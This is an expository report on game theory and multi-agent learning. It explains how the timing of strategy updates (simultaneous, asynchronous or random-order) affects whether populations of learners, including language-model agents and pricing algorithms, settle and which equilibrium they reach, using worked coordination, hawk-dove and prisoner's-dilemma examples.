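# How the timing of strategy updates decides which equilibrium a population of learners reaches

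## Games with several equilibria and agents that learn

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's payoff depends on what the others do. Many of these situations have more than one stable outcome. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and once nearly everybody does one, nobody gains by doing the other. In economics, equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which stable outcome a population will reach. The payoffs alone often do not determine this. It also depends on timing, that is, who reconsiders their choice at a given moment and whether they do so together or in turn.

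An experiment with language models in *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gives an idea of how much timing can matter. Five copies of one model sat around a virtual table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent could eat only when it held both forks next to it. This is the dining philosophers problem, an old exercise in computer science. Its typical failure is deadlock, where every agent holds one fork and nobody can eat. When five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, chose their moves simultaneously, 90% of 30 episodes ended in deadlock. When they moved one after another in a fixed order, none did. Identical agents that choose simultaneously from identical positions tend to make the same move, whereas an agent that moves in turn knows which forks its neighbours have just taken. Taking turns reduced deadlock even among agents that picked their moves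 at random, from 13% to zero.

Turn-taking did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about as often when agents acted in turn (60%) as when they acted simultaneously (55%), because it kept waiting until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used newer models and somewhat different rules, and reports deadlock in 10% to 53% of episodes for four commercial models that took turns in shuffled order. These agents also learn nothing from one episode to the next, whereas most of the theory concerns agents that interact repeatedly and occasionally reconsider a standing strategy. Each occasion for reconsidering is an update, and this report concerns the timing of those updates.

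### Strategies, equilibria and best responses

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) described a game by its players, a finite list of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every combination of strategies. A player may pick one strategy (a pure strategy) or choose among several with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can increase their own payoff by changing strategy alone.

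Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize over their strategies, and many games have more than one. One of his examples has two equilibria in pure strategies, with payoffs to the two players of 1 and 2 in the first and 2 and 1 in the second. He remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the first, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain this tendency.

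An agent's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing now. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent is already playing a best response. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026) point out in *Awareness in collective decision-making* that if agents always switch to a best response when they update, the states where the population can come to rest are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. Ties aside, this is true under any timing in which every agent keeps getting chances to update. Timing therefore can't change which states are possible resting places, but it can change which of them the population reaches and whether it reaches any.

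### A coordination game

Two agents each choose A or B. In the table, the payoff of the agent choosing the row comes first.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Play B | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are Nash equilibria. If only one agent switches strategy, its payoff falls from 4 to 3 at (A,A) and from 2 to 0 at (B,B). Games of this type are called stag hunts, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each.

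(A,A) gives both agents a higher payoff than (B,B), which makes it the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But if an agent treats the other's two choices as equally likely, its average payoff is 2 from A and 2.5 from B, so (B,B) is the risk-dominant equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both concepts, held in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when the two conflict. Harsanyi reversed this in 1995 and took risk dominance as the criterion.

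When the players' payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. In the table above, the products are 4 for (B,B) and 1 for (A,A). In Nash's example they are 30 and 6, and he reported a tendency towards the equilibrium with the product of 30.

The same payoffs can describe a large population whose members meet at random. If a share x of the others plays A, an agent earns 4x on average by playing A and 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x, by playing B. A is therefore the better choice when more than two thirds of the others play it. At exactly two thirds everyone is indifferent, which makes this a third equilibrium, but a fragile one, because a small shift toward either choice makes that choice more attractive. The set of starting points from which learning leads to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Under best responses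 in a large population, B's basin contains the starting points where less than two thirds of agents play A, and A's basin contains those where more do.

Agents also make mistakes, and many models therefore use a noisy best response. One of the most popular is the logit response, which Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, defines by making the probability of each strategy proportional to exp(beta × its payoff). (He writes the formula with a noise level, which is 1/beta.) In the coordination game the probability of choosing A comes to

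1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (3x − 2))).

When beta is zero, the agent picks A or B with equal probability, and as beta grows, its choice approaches the exact best response. Mistakes that reduce the payoff more are rarer. At beta = 4, an agent surrounded by A players picks B, which lowers its payoff by 1, about 1.8% of the time. An agent surrounded by B players picks A, which lowers its payoff by 2, about 0.03% of the time.

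Whether AI agents behave like this has to be tested empirically. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a stag hunt, uses the classical theories as reference points but includes the warning that these theories do not establish that such agents follow the belief dynamics they assume.

### The potential

Some games have a potential, a single function of everyone's choices. When any one agent switches alone, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. For the coordination game, we can set the potential to 0 when one agent plays A and the other plays B. If the B player switches to A, its payoff rises from 3 to 4, so the potential at (A,A) is 1. If the A player switches to B, its payoff rises from 0 to 2, so the potential at (B,B) is 2.

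| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 1 | 0 |
| Play B | 0 | 2 |

The potential peaks at (B,B), although both agents earn more at (A,A). This is because the potential measures what agents gain by switching, not how much they earn.

An agent that switches alone to a better strategy raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many strategy profiles, so play must eventually stop if agents switch one at a time and only for a gain. This argument fails when two agents switch at the same time. From (A,B), each agent's best response is to copy the other. If both do so at once, they move to (B,A), where the potential is still 0.

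When everyone in a larger group plays everyone else, the potential is the sum over all pairs. For eleven agents, it is 110 when all play B and 55 when all play A. Between these two extremes it falls to a minimum of 33, when seven agents play A and four play B.

### The prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents can cooperate or defect. Each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

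| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The timing of updates can affect how often learners cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Timing makes no such difference for agents that best-respond, because they always defect. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, studied simple pricing algorithms that keep a running value for each price and revise only the value of the price they last charged. With two prices, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation. The algorithms repeatedly returned to cooperation when they updated together, but defected most of the time when they updated separately.

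Hawk-dove is a game in which two agents compete for one prize. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 in work on animal conflict. Each agent can claim the prize (hawk) or yield (dove), and each prefers that the other yields. If both claim the prize, they fight and both end up worse off, while if both yield, they share it.

| | Other claims | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
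| Yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

When two agents each choose whether to claim a prize or yield it, the best response is to do the opposite of the other agent. There are two equilibria in pure strategies, in which one agent claims and the other yields, and a mixed one in which both claim half the time. If both agents start by claiming and best-respond at the same time, they keep switching between both yielding and both claiming. If only one updates, it yields and the other gets the prize, but if both had started by yielding, the first to update would get it.

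These two games also have potentials. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when one agent defects and 3 when both defect. In hawk-dove, the potential is 1 when exactly one agent claims and 0 otherwise.

### Whether play settles, where it settles first, and where it stays

Asking which equilibrium a population will reach can mean several things, and the answers may differ for the same game and the same agents.

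Play may never settle. Two agents in the coordination game that start at (A,B) and always best-respond at the same time will alternate between (A,B) and (B,A) forever. Similarly, in *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018), where players exchange proposals with their neighbours, the proposals always converge if players change one at a time but can cycle endlessly if all change at once. Moving one at a time does not always guarantee convergence, however. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, drew payoffs at random and varied only the order of turns. With more than two players, the share of games in which a fixed rotation reaches a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero as the games grow, while a random order reaches one in almost every large game that has one. In games with a potential, the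 order hardly affects whether play settles. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that any game dynamics meeting a minimal set of requirements will fail to converge to Nash equilibria in some games.

If play does settle, the order of updates can decide which equilibrium it reaches first from a given start. When two agents start at (A,B) and the A player updates first, it switches to B and both stay there, earning 2 each. If the B player updates first, both end up at A and earn 4 each. The order also matters for the eleven agents at the bottom of the valley, seven on A and four on B. An A player has six A players among its ten opponents, fewer than two thirds, and would switch to B. A B player has seven and would switch to A. If they update one at a time, the first switch determines whether the whole group ends up at A or B. If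 all eleven update together, they all switch, leaving four on A, and in the next round everybody chooses B. Far from the dividing line, the order of single updates doesn't affect the outcome, because every agent that updates chooses the same strategy.

Because logit choice is noisy, agents choose every strategy with some probability, and the population eventually leaves any equilibrium it has settled into. Where it spends most of its time in the long run is therefore a separate question from which equilibrium it reaches first. Sandholm calculated this long-run behavior for 100 agents that update one at a time in a stag hunt where hare yields a certain 2, and stag yields 3 if the partner also chooses stag and 0 otherwise. These payoffs differ from those in the coordination game, but stag's advantage over hare is 3x − 2, the same as A's advantage over B. Logit choices depend only on this difference,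 so his figures also apply to the coordination game.

At beta = 4, a large population that starts with more than about 76.5% on A moves to a state with roughly 97.6% on A and stays there for a long time. A population that starts with a lower share on A moves to almost all B. Over an unlimited time the start stops mattering, and the 100 agents spend virtually all of it with 99 or 100 of them on B, because jumps between the two states are rare but those from A to B are far more frequent than those back. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a general result of this kind for symmetric two-strategy games with two strict equilibria, in which each agent would lose by deviating alone. In their model, occasional random changes of strategy select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if it keeps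 positive long-run probability as the noise goes to zero. In the coordination game with logit agents updating one at a time, the stochastically stable equilibrium is (B,B), even for a population that began at (A,A) and may stay there for a long time.

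## Writing down who updates when

The first step in predicting which equilibrium a population will reach is to write down which agents can update at each moment. "The agents adapt to each other over time" is too vague, because it could describe two agents at (A,B) that take turns and settle after one switch, or two that update at the same time and swap strategies forever.

### Update processes

*The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) allows for almost any timing of updates. In each period, a random draw selects a set of agents. Everyone in the set chooses again, given what the others were doing just before, and everyone else keeps their strategy. An update process is the probability distribution over these sets. The only requirement is that every agent belongs to at least one set with positive probability, so that everyone eventually gets a chance to change strategy.

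With two agents there are four possible sets:

| | Only agent 1 | Only agent 2 | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous updating | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent updating, each with probability p | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | p² | (1 − p)² |
| Simultaneous updating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Asynchronous updating only requires that exactly one agent updates in each period, so one agent may get more turns than another. According to *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011), unequal turns don't affect where logit agents spend their time in the long run if the game has a potential and every agent gets some turns.

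Even when agents update independently, two or more often update in the same period. If eleven agents each update with probability 0.1 in each period, exactly one updates in 38% of periods, none in 31%, and two or more in 30%.

An update process is regular if each agent has a positive probability of being the only one to update. Asynchronous updating is regular, and so is independent updating when p lies strictly between 0 and 1, but simultaneous updating is not. Two best-responding agents at (A,B) will stop swapping under any regular process, because eventually one of them updates alone and matches the other. If both update together in 99% of periods and each updates alone in 0.5%, the process is regular, but the swapping lasts 100 periods on average.

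The lottery has the same odds in every period, whatever happened before. A fixed rotation does not fit this definition because who moves next depends on who moved last, and agents that update when things go badly do not fit it either. For example, *CORAL* (2026) presents a system in which several AI agents search for solutions to open-ended problems, and an agent receives one kind of prompt only when its results have stopped improving. Describing such a system requires separate probabilities for each situation the agents can be in.

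### Poisson clocks

Many models have no periods and let agents update at any moment. Sandholm gives each agent a "stochastic alarm clock" that rings at random times. It is a Poisson clock, so the average wait between rings is 1/R, where R is the clock's rate, and the remaining wait does not depend on how long the agent has already waited. With N such agents, rings arrive at a total rate of NR, and each ring is equally likely to belong to any of them. If the rates differ, an agent's chance of getting the next ring is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

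Agents with independent Poisson clocks update asynchronously, because the clocks almost never ring together. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains this with a red and a green light bulb that flash at random, with rates λ₁ and λ₂. In a short interval of length δ, the red bulb flashes with probability about λ₁δ and the green one with probability about λ₂δ, so both flash with probability about λ₁λ₂δ². Halving the interval therefore halves the chance that a given bulb flashes but cuts the chance that both do to a quarter. Two agents that each update once an hour on average will update within the same clock minute about once in 60 hours, and within the same second about once in 150 days.

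Real updates take time, however. Suppose agents update every 30 minutes on average and need a minute to read the situation and act. With two agents, the other is in the middle of an update about 3% of the time. With 100 agents, at least one other is in the middle of an update about 96% of the time. This may not matter much if each agent responds to the whole population, since on average only about three of the other 99 are updating at once. It matters more if an agent depends on a few neighbours who tend to act at the same time.

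Ordinary timers also differ from Poisson clocks. Two agents whose 30-minute timers start ten minutes apart will alternate for as long as the timers stay accurate, while two whose timers start together will always update together.

### One number for the degree of synchrony

Conjeaud and colleagues, in their experiments with pricing algorithms, vary the timing with a single parameter, q. Two agents each have a Poisson clock with rate λ/2. When one agent's clock rings, that agent updates, and the other joins it with probability q. At each ring, then, both update with probability q, and each updates alone with probability (1 − q)/2. Updating is asynchronous at q = 0 and simultaneous at q = 1, and the process is regular for every q below 1. (The letter can cause confusion, because *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) uses q for the whole distribution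 over sets of agents.)

Two best-responding agents at (A,B) settle at the first ring that only one of them acts on. This takes 1/(1 − q) rings on average, or one ring at q = 0 and ten at q = 0.9. If two agents instead update independently, each with probability p per period, then q = p/(2 − p), ignoring the periods in which nobody updates. For agents that each update half the time, q is one third.

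Raising q also makes each agent update more often. Each agent updates at its own rings and at some of the other's, so its rate rises from λ/2 at q = 0 to λ at q = 1. In their main experiments, Conjeaud and colleagues therefore shortened the runs with a higher q so that each algorithm still averaged a million updates. Without this correction, it would be hard to tell whether a difference came from updating together or from updating more.

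The same q can describe three real arrangements:

- One agent's change triggers another's. A seller's software may monitor a competitor's website and reprice when the competitor does. Here q measures how reliably it catches the change in real time.
- A common shock moves both agents. A seller that runs low on stock reprices alone, while a surge in demand makes both sellers reprice. Here q is the share of events that affect both.
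- A platform allots the slots. If sellers have to change their prices through a marketplace's software, the marketplace can decide how often they do so together, and q is a design choice.

Conjeaud and colleagues show that these arrangements are mathematically equivalent, but a change in the rules would affect them differently. A ban on monitoring competitors' websites would lower q in the first case and leave it unchanged in the other two. The equivalence also requires a triggered agent to choose without seeing the new choice that triggered it. If the A player at (A,B) switches to B and the other agent sees this before choosing, the updates are sequential, however short the gap between them. The other agent then stays at B and play settles.

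With more than two agents, q alone does not determine how many update together. With eleven agents and a q of one half, if one agent's update triggers each of the others separately, five others join on average, and all ten join only about once in 1,000 rings. If a common shock instead hits everybody at half of the rings, all eleven update at those rings and only one updates at the rest. In the coordination game, only the common shock regularly produces the joint update that moves the group of seven A players and four B players to B.

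### What counts as an update for an AI agent

In the coordination game, a strategy is just a choice between A and B. AI agents have more parts that can change. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divide an agent system into its models, their context (prompts and memory), their tools, and the architecture that connects them. They count a change as self-evolution only if it has a lasting effect on the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. This is a useful test for updates as well, because an agent that follows a one-off instruction hasn't changed its strategy. Depending on the question, an update could be:

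- A new action, such as a different price. This is a change of strategy only if the strategy is a fixed action. An algorithm that always matches its competitor can change its price every hour and keep the same strategy.
- A new policy after a batch of training. The agent gathers experience under one policy, and the policy changes when the batch ends.
- A changed memory or prompt. *EvoTest* (2025) describes a system that rewrites an agent's prompt, memory, settings and tool routines between attempts at a task, without retraining the model. *CoEvolve* (2026) changes how a team of agents works together along with the memories that support this, so one update can affect several agents.
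- A new model version. When a developer replaces a model, every agent that runs on it may change at once, even if the agents' owners have never heard of each other.

These updates can follow different processes in the same population. Agents might choose actions one at a time for months and then all switch to a new model on the same day. Some agents also influence when they update. In *CORAL*, an agent gets a prompt to reflect on its work after every evaluation by default, but it can change this to every third one. Another prompt depends on the total number of evaluations by all agents, so one agent's work can make another update sooner.

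### Frequency, learning rate and commitment

People may call an agent fast for any of three different properties: updating often, moving far at each update, or being able to abandon a choice quickly.

The learning rate determines how far an agent moves in each update. Conjeaud and colleagues set it to 0.1, so an algorithm's new estimate of what a price is worth is 90% old estimate and 10% new information. After ten updates, the original estimate still has a weight of 35%. A single update with a learning rate of 0.65 leaves the same weight, but it uses one observation instead of ten and gives the other agent no chance to react in between.

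In simple models, a choice binds an agent until its next update. In practice, a seller might recalculate its best price every hour but be able to change the posted price only once a week. Its competitors face a fixed price for that week, no matter how quickly the seller learns. They also know when the week ends, whereas a commitment that lasts until a Poisson clock rings could end at any moment. In models with a deadline, agents may revise a planned action several times, and only the last version takes effect, so an early choice hardly binds them.

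### Other meanings of "asynchronous"

In some papers on pricing algorithms, "asynchronous" does not refer to who updates when. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, call an algorithm asynchronous if it learns only about the price it has just charged, and synchronous if it also estimates what the other prices would have earned. Either way, both firms set a price in every period, so the timing is always simultaneous.

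Confusing the two meanings of "asynchronous" can reverse a conclusion. In Asker and colleagues' simulations, asynchronous algorithms reached a median price of 8.34, far above the Nash equilibrium prices of 2.03 and 2.13. Conjeaud and colleagues found that asynchronous timing makes high prices less likely. The findings are compatible because Conjeaud and colleagues' algorithms learn only about the price they have just charged, which makes them asynchronous in Asker and colleagues' sense at every value of q. Conjeaud and colleagues also point out that other researchers use "synchrony" for how often two algorithms choose the same action.

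In computer science, "asynchronous" often refers to unreliable communication. *Asynchronous Best-Reply Dynamics* (Nisan, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) studies settings such as internet routing, where news of other agents' choices can arrive late or get lost. Several agents may update at the same time, or respond to choices that others have already abandoned.

### A worksheet for agents on a shared platform

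Moltbook is a social network whose participants are all AI agents. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework with a timer that makes an agent visit the site, fetch a shared instruction file and follow it. Suppose these agents play a coordination game in which they have to settle on one of two labels for the same topic.

The timer's setting gives only a rough idea of how often agents update. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports a default of 30 minutes. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) gives about four hours for visits to Moltbook and says incoming messages can also trigger an OpenClaw agent. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found no dominant four-hour rhythm in the site's first week and at most weak evidence that agents acted in step. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social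 Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own agents to run every 20 minutes. A full week at that pace would be 504 sessions, but the agents completed about 400 each, and the researchers had to restart some by hand after they hit technical limits.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the 100 most active agents behaved like Poisson clocks. They pooled 545,833 gaps between actions and found that 26% lasted less than a second, far more than a Poisson process would produce. Pooling weakens this test, because agents with different rates could fail it together even if each had its own Poisson clock. Still, one would expect rapid bursts separated by long pauses if agents take several actions per session. If an agent picks its label once per session, the whole burst is one update.

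When a post on Moltbook gets any comments, the first typically arrives within 55 seconds. Posts could be triggering agents, but agents that visit on timers could also respond this quickly. The site had over 15,000 active agents a day in early February 2026, and that many agents on unsynchronized 30-minute timers would make 500 visits a minute.

| | Choosing a label | Getting new instructions |
|---|---|---|
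| Who can update alone? | Any agent, when its timer fires | No agent through the shared file, though an owner can change one agent's prompt or model |
| Who triggers whom? | Mostly nobody, though an incoming message can start a session | The platform triggers every agent that fetches the file |
| At what rate? | Every 30 minutes by default, with interruptions | Six changes in 40 days |
| What does an agent know when it updates? | The current feed, but not choices in progress or its own earlier sessions | The new file, from its next check onwards |

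Independent clocks are a reasonable first description of how agents update their choice of label, and the process is regular. New instructions cause nearly simultaneous updates, because agents on the default timer all fetch the same file within about half an hour. If the platform added a step that required label A, a population that had settled on B could move to A even though no agent would have gained by switching alone. A recommendation might change nothing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until the platform made upvoting an explicit step in their checklist.

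## Checking whether the population settles at all

Before asking which equilibrium a population will reach, one has to check that it will reach one. Even two agents with identical interests can fail to. Suppose each chooses a or b, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays b | 3 | 1 |

The equilibria are (b,a), where both agents get a payoff of 3, and (a,b), where both get 2. If both start at a, they get 0, and each agent's best response is b, because it would get more by switching while the other stayed at a. When both switch at once, they reach (b,b) and get 1. Each agent's best response is now a, so both switch back to (a,a). Agents that always update together alternate between these two profiles forever and get 0.5 on average.

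The cycle ends once one agent updates alone, and the timing of that update determines which equilibrium the agents reach. If agent 1 updates alone at (a,a), both agents end up with a payoff of 3, but if it does so at (b,b), they end up with 2.

The cycle arises because, when two agents update together, their choices form two independent chains. In one chain, agent 1's choice in odd rounds depends only on agent 2's choice in even rounds, and vice versa. The remaining choices form the other chain. Each chain raises the potential until it reaches an equilibrium, as ordinary turn-taking does. Here one chain has stopped at (b,a) and the other at (a,b), so every round combines agent 1's choice from one equilibrium with agent 2's choice from the other.

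*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) uses these chains to prove that such cycles are the normal outcome for two agents with many strategies. If the potential is random and the number of strategies is large enough, the agents enter a two-round cycle within about ten rounds with at least 95% probability. But in simulations with three or four agents, simultaneous updating usually led to an equilibrium. Both patterns also appeared when the agents' payoffs were highly correlated but not identical.

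### Separable update processes

In 2014, Coucheney, Durand, Gaujal and Touati worked out how much solo updating a population needs to reach equilibrium. Their theorem covers best-response potential games, in which each agent's best response maximizes the same function of everyone's choices, given the others' choices. This class includes every game with a potential. If best responses are always unique, noiseless best-response play reaches an equilibrium with probability one in every such game if and only if the update process is separable.

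To test for separability, we list the sets of agents that have a positive probability of updating together. We find a set with only one agent, cross that agent out of every set, and look for another set with only one agent left. The process is separable if this can continue until no agents remain. Formally, the list must contain sets K₁, …, Kₙ, one for each of the n agents, such that each set adds exactly one agent who was not in the earlier ones.

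| Sets that can update | Separable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Yes | Every agent can update alone |
| {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} | Yes | Crossing out 1 leaves 2 alone, and crossing out 2 leaves 3 alone |
| {1}, {2,3} | No | Agents 2 and 3 only ever update together |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | No | No agent can update alone |

Every regular process is separable, but some separable processes are not regular. For example, suppose agent 1's update sometimes triggers agent 2's, which sometimes triggers agent 3's. Agents 2 and 3 never update alone, so the process is not regular, but it is still separable. If agents 2 and 3 instead run on the same model and change only when its developer replaces it, they always update together, and the process is not separable, however often agent 1 updates alone.

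*General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) gives the proof. If play starts at a profile that is not an equilibrium and the sets K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ come up in that order, every agent gets a chance to update, so someone eventually switches. By then, all but one member of the set have already had a chance to leave this profile and stayed, so exactly one agent switches and the potential rises. The same sequence of sets can then come up again from the new profile, and after finitely many rises play must be at an equilibrium. Such a run of draws has positive probability from any starting point, so it eventually occurs. Other draws may lower the potential, but they only delay convergence.

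The other half of the proof requires a game that never settles unless an agent updates alone. Let three agents each pick a number from 0 to 4. Each agent loses an amount equal to the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 5, so they all want the sum to be a multiple of 5. If the remainder is 2, each agent's best response is to lower its number by 2, wrapping from 0 back to 4. If one agent does this, the remainder becomes 0 and the game settles. If two do it, the remainder becomes 3, and if two update again, it returns to 2. If all three update every time, the remainder cycles through 2, 1, 3 and 4.

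In general, m agents updating together turn a remainder of h into (1 − m)h. If the number of options is a prime larger than the number of agents, (1 − m)h is a multiple of that prime only if m = 1. The argument also covers processes in which only some agents can be crossed out. The agents that can be crossed out each get a single option, and the others play the number game.

A population that fails the test may still settle, because the theorem guarantees only that some game can keep it from settling. In the prisoner's dilemma, best-responding agents end up defecting even if they always update together. The proof also fails if agents can switch between equally good strategies, because a solo update then need not raise the potential.

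The theorem also assumes that updates take no time. In *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games*, Durand, Garin and Gaujal (2018) gave agents independent Poisson clocks but had each agent spend a fixed time computing its best response. An agent may then respond to a choice that another is about to abandon, which can lower the potential. Play still settles with probability one, because a long enough run of updates without overlaps eventually occurs. When the potential is random, play settles on average before all agents have updated four times. In simulations with up to 250 agents, it settled soonest when the clocks ran fast enough that an update had about a 78% chance of overlapping with another.

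### Weakly acyclic games

Some games have no potential function, but play still settles if agents get enough chances to update alone. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 sit in a ring, numbered from left to right, and each decides whether to join a project. An agent wants to join unless its right-hand neighbour is out and its left-hand neighbour is in. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for everyone to join.

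Suppose agents 1 and 3 start in, agent 2 starts out, and they update in the fixed order 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 leaves, agent 2 joins, agent 3 leaves, agent 1 joins, agent 2 leaves and agent 3 joins, which returns them to where they started. A potential would have to rise six times and end at its original value, so this game can't have one. If agent 2 had updated first, though, it would have joined and everyone would have stayed in. When a random agent updates each time, the group reaches the equilibrium after six updates on average.

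This retells an example from Milchtaich (2017), *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one sequence of best responses by one agent at a time leads to a pure-strategy equilibrium. In a game with a potential, every such sequence leads to one, as long as agents switch only when they gain by it.

Occasional solo updates are enough in a weakly acyclic game if every agent gets them. An update process with this property is called regular. From any profile, there is then a positive chance that the right agents will update alone in the right order to reach an equilibrium. When best responses are unique, no agent leaves that equilibrium afterwards. Separability was enough in potential games because any agent's solo switch is progress, but in a weakly acyclic game it may matter which agent switches.

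Examining every profile of a large game can be hard, but Milchtaich lists some shortcuts. One is to delete strategies that are never a best response, then repeat this with the smaller game. If only equilibria remain at the end, the original game is weakly acyclic. Any finite game in which agents move one after another and see all earlier moves is also weakly acyclic. A third sufficient condition is that every smaller game made by deleting strategies has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies; having at least one isn't enough.

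### The order of turns in randomly drawn games

The ring shows that agents who update in a fixed rotation can fail to settle in a game where they would settle if they updated in random order. Heinrich and colleagues found this to be typical of large random games that have more than two agents and a pure-strategy equilibrium. About 63% of large random games have such an equilibrium, so agents updating in random order settle in about that share.

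A rotation fails so often because it can't recover from a repeat. If an agent faces the same choices by the others as on an earlier turn, it responds the same way, and because the order of agents is fixed, everything afterwards repeats too. Let q be the number of combinations of others' strategies that the agent with the most strategies could face. (This q is unrelated to the degree of synchrony.) A repeat typically occurs after on the order of √q turns, and each turn has at most about a 1/q chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the overall chance is roughly 1/√q, apart from factors that change more slowly. Each additional agent with two strategies doubles q, which cuts the chance by about 30%.

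With two agents, the order of updates doesn't affect whether play settles. When turns are random, the same agent sometimes updates twice in a row, and the second update changes nothing. The agents therefore pass through the same profiles as they would if they alternated, but at half the speed. If both have m strategies, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is about √(π/m), or 25% with 50 strategies each.

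Mathematicians have proved the result for random turns when there are many agents with two strategies each, and simulations suggest that it holds more widely. Heinrich and colleagues simulated repeating schedules that contained some random turns. The longer the random part, the more often three agents reached an equilibrium, but the longer they took to reach it. A platform that assigns turns can therefore reduce the risk of endless cycles by shuffling the order, but agents then take longer to settle.

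### Reinforcement learners on different schedules

So far, agents have known their best responses. Agents that learn from experience have to estimate them, and the estimates can be wrong if other agents change their behavior during data collection. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, studied agents that see the state of their environment, their own actions and their own costs, but not the other agents' actions. Each agent follows one policy for a long phase, apart from occasional random actions, while estimating the long-run cost of each action in each state. At the end of the phase, the agent keeps its policy if that policy seems close enough to the best. Otherwise it usually switches to an apparent best response, but with a fixed probability, called inertia, it keeps its old policy.

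An earlier version of the algorithm required all agents to end their phases at the same time. This gave each agent a stable environment to learn in, but it also meant that agents could get stuck in a cycle by repeatedly switching together. Inertia, the probability that an agent keeps its current strategy when it wants to switch, can break the cycle. If two agents both want to switch and each has an inertia of 0.2, exactly one of them will switch 32% of the time.

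Without a common schedule, other agents' policies may change in the middle of a phase. The earlier algorithm lowered its learning rate over time, so outdated observations could keep a lot of weight. Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the learning rate constant. At the rate of 0.08 used in their simulation, an old estimate keeps less than 2% of its weight after 50 new observations of the same action in the same state.

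In weakly acyclic games, agents that update their strategies between learning phases will provably be at an equilibrium with probability as close to one as desired at any sufficiently late time, provided the learning rates are small enough and the phases long enough. The longest phase also can't exceed the shortest by more than a fixed factor, because agents that update very often could keep disrupting one that updates rarely. This guarantee is weaker than settling permanently, since a bad run of data can still lead an agent away from an equilibrium.

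In the simulation, two agents had phases of random length, between 5,000 and 15,000 rounds. They started at an equilibrium in 26% of 500 runs. They were at one in 62% of runs after 10,000 rounds and in 98% after 40,000, by which time each agent had completed about four phases. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) proved that a related algorithm converges in weakly acyclic games. Its agents move only part of the way towards their new estimates at each update. These agents also need to collect enough data between updates.

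### Pure conflict

When one agent's gain is the other's loss, solo updates may not be enough for the population to settle. Suppose one agent chooses x to minimize the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each agent adjusts its number by a small step in the direction that helps it, so x falls by hy and y rises by hx, where h is the learning rate.

If both agents step at the same time, the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

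(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The distance grows in every round, however small h is. At h = 0.1, it doubles about every 139 rounds.

Now let x move first, to x′ = x − hy, and let y respond to the new value, moving to y′ = y + hx′. The quantity x² + y² − hxy then stays the same:

x′² + y′² − hx′y′ = x′² + yy′ = x′² + y² + hx′y = xx′ + y² = x² + y² − hxy.

For h below 2, all the points with a given value of this quantity lie on an ellipse around the equilibrium. The agents stay on the ellipse and never reach its centre. With h = 1 and a start at (1,0), the paths are:

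| Round | Both step together | x steps, then y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
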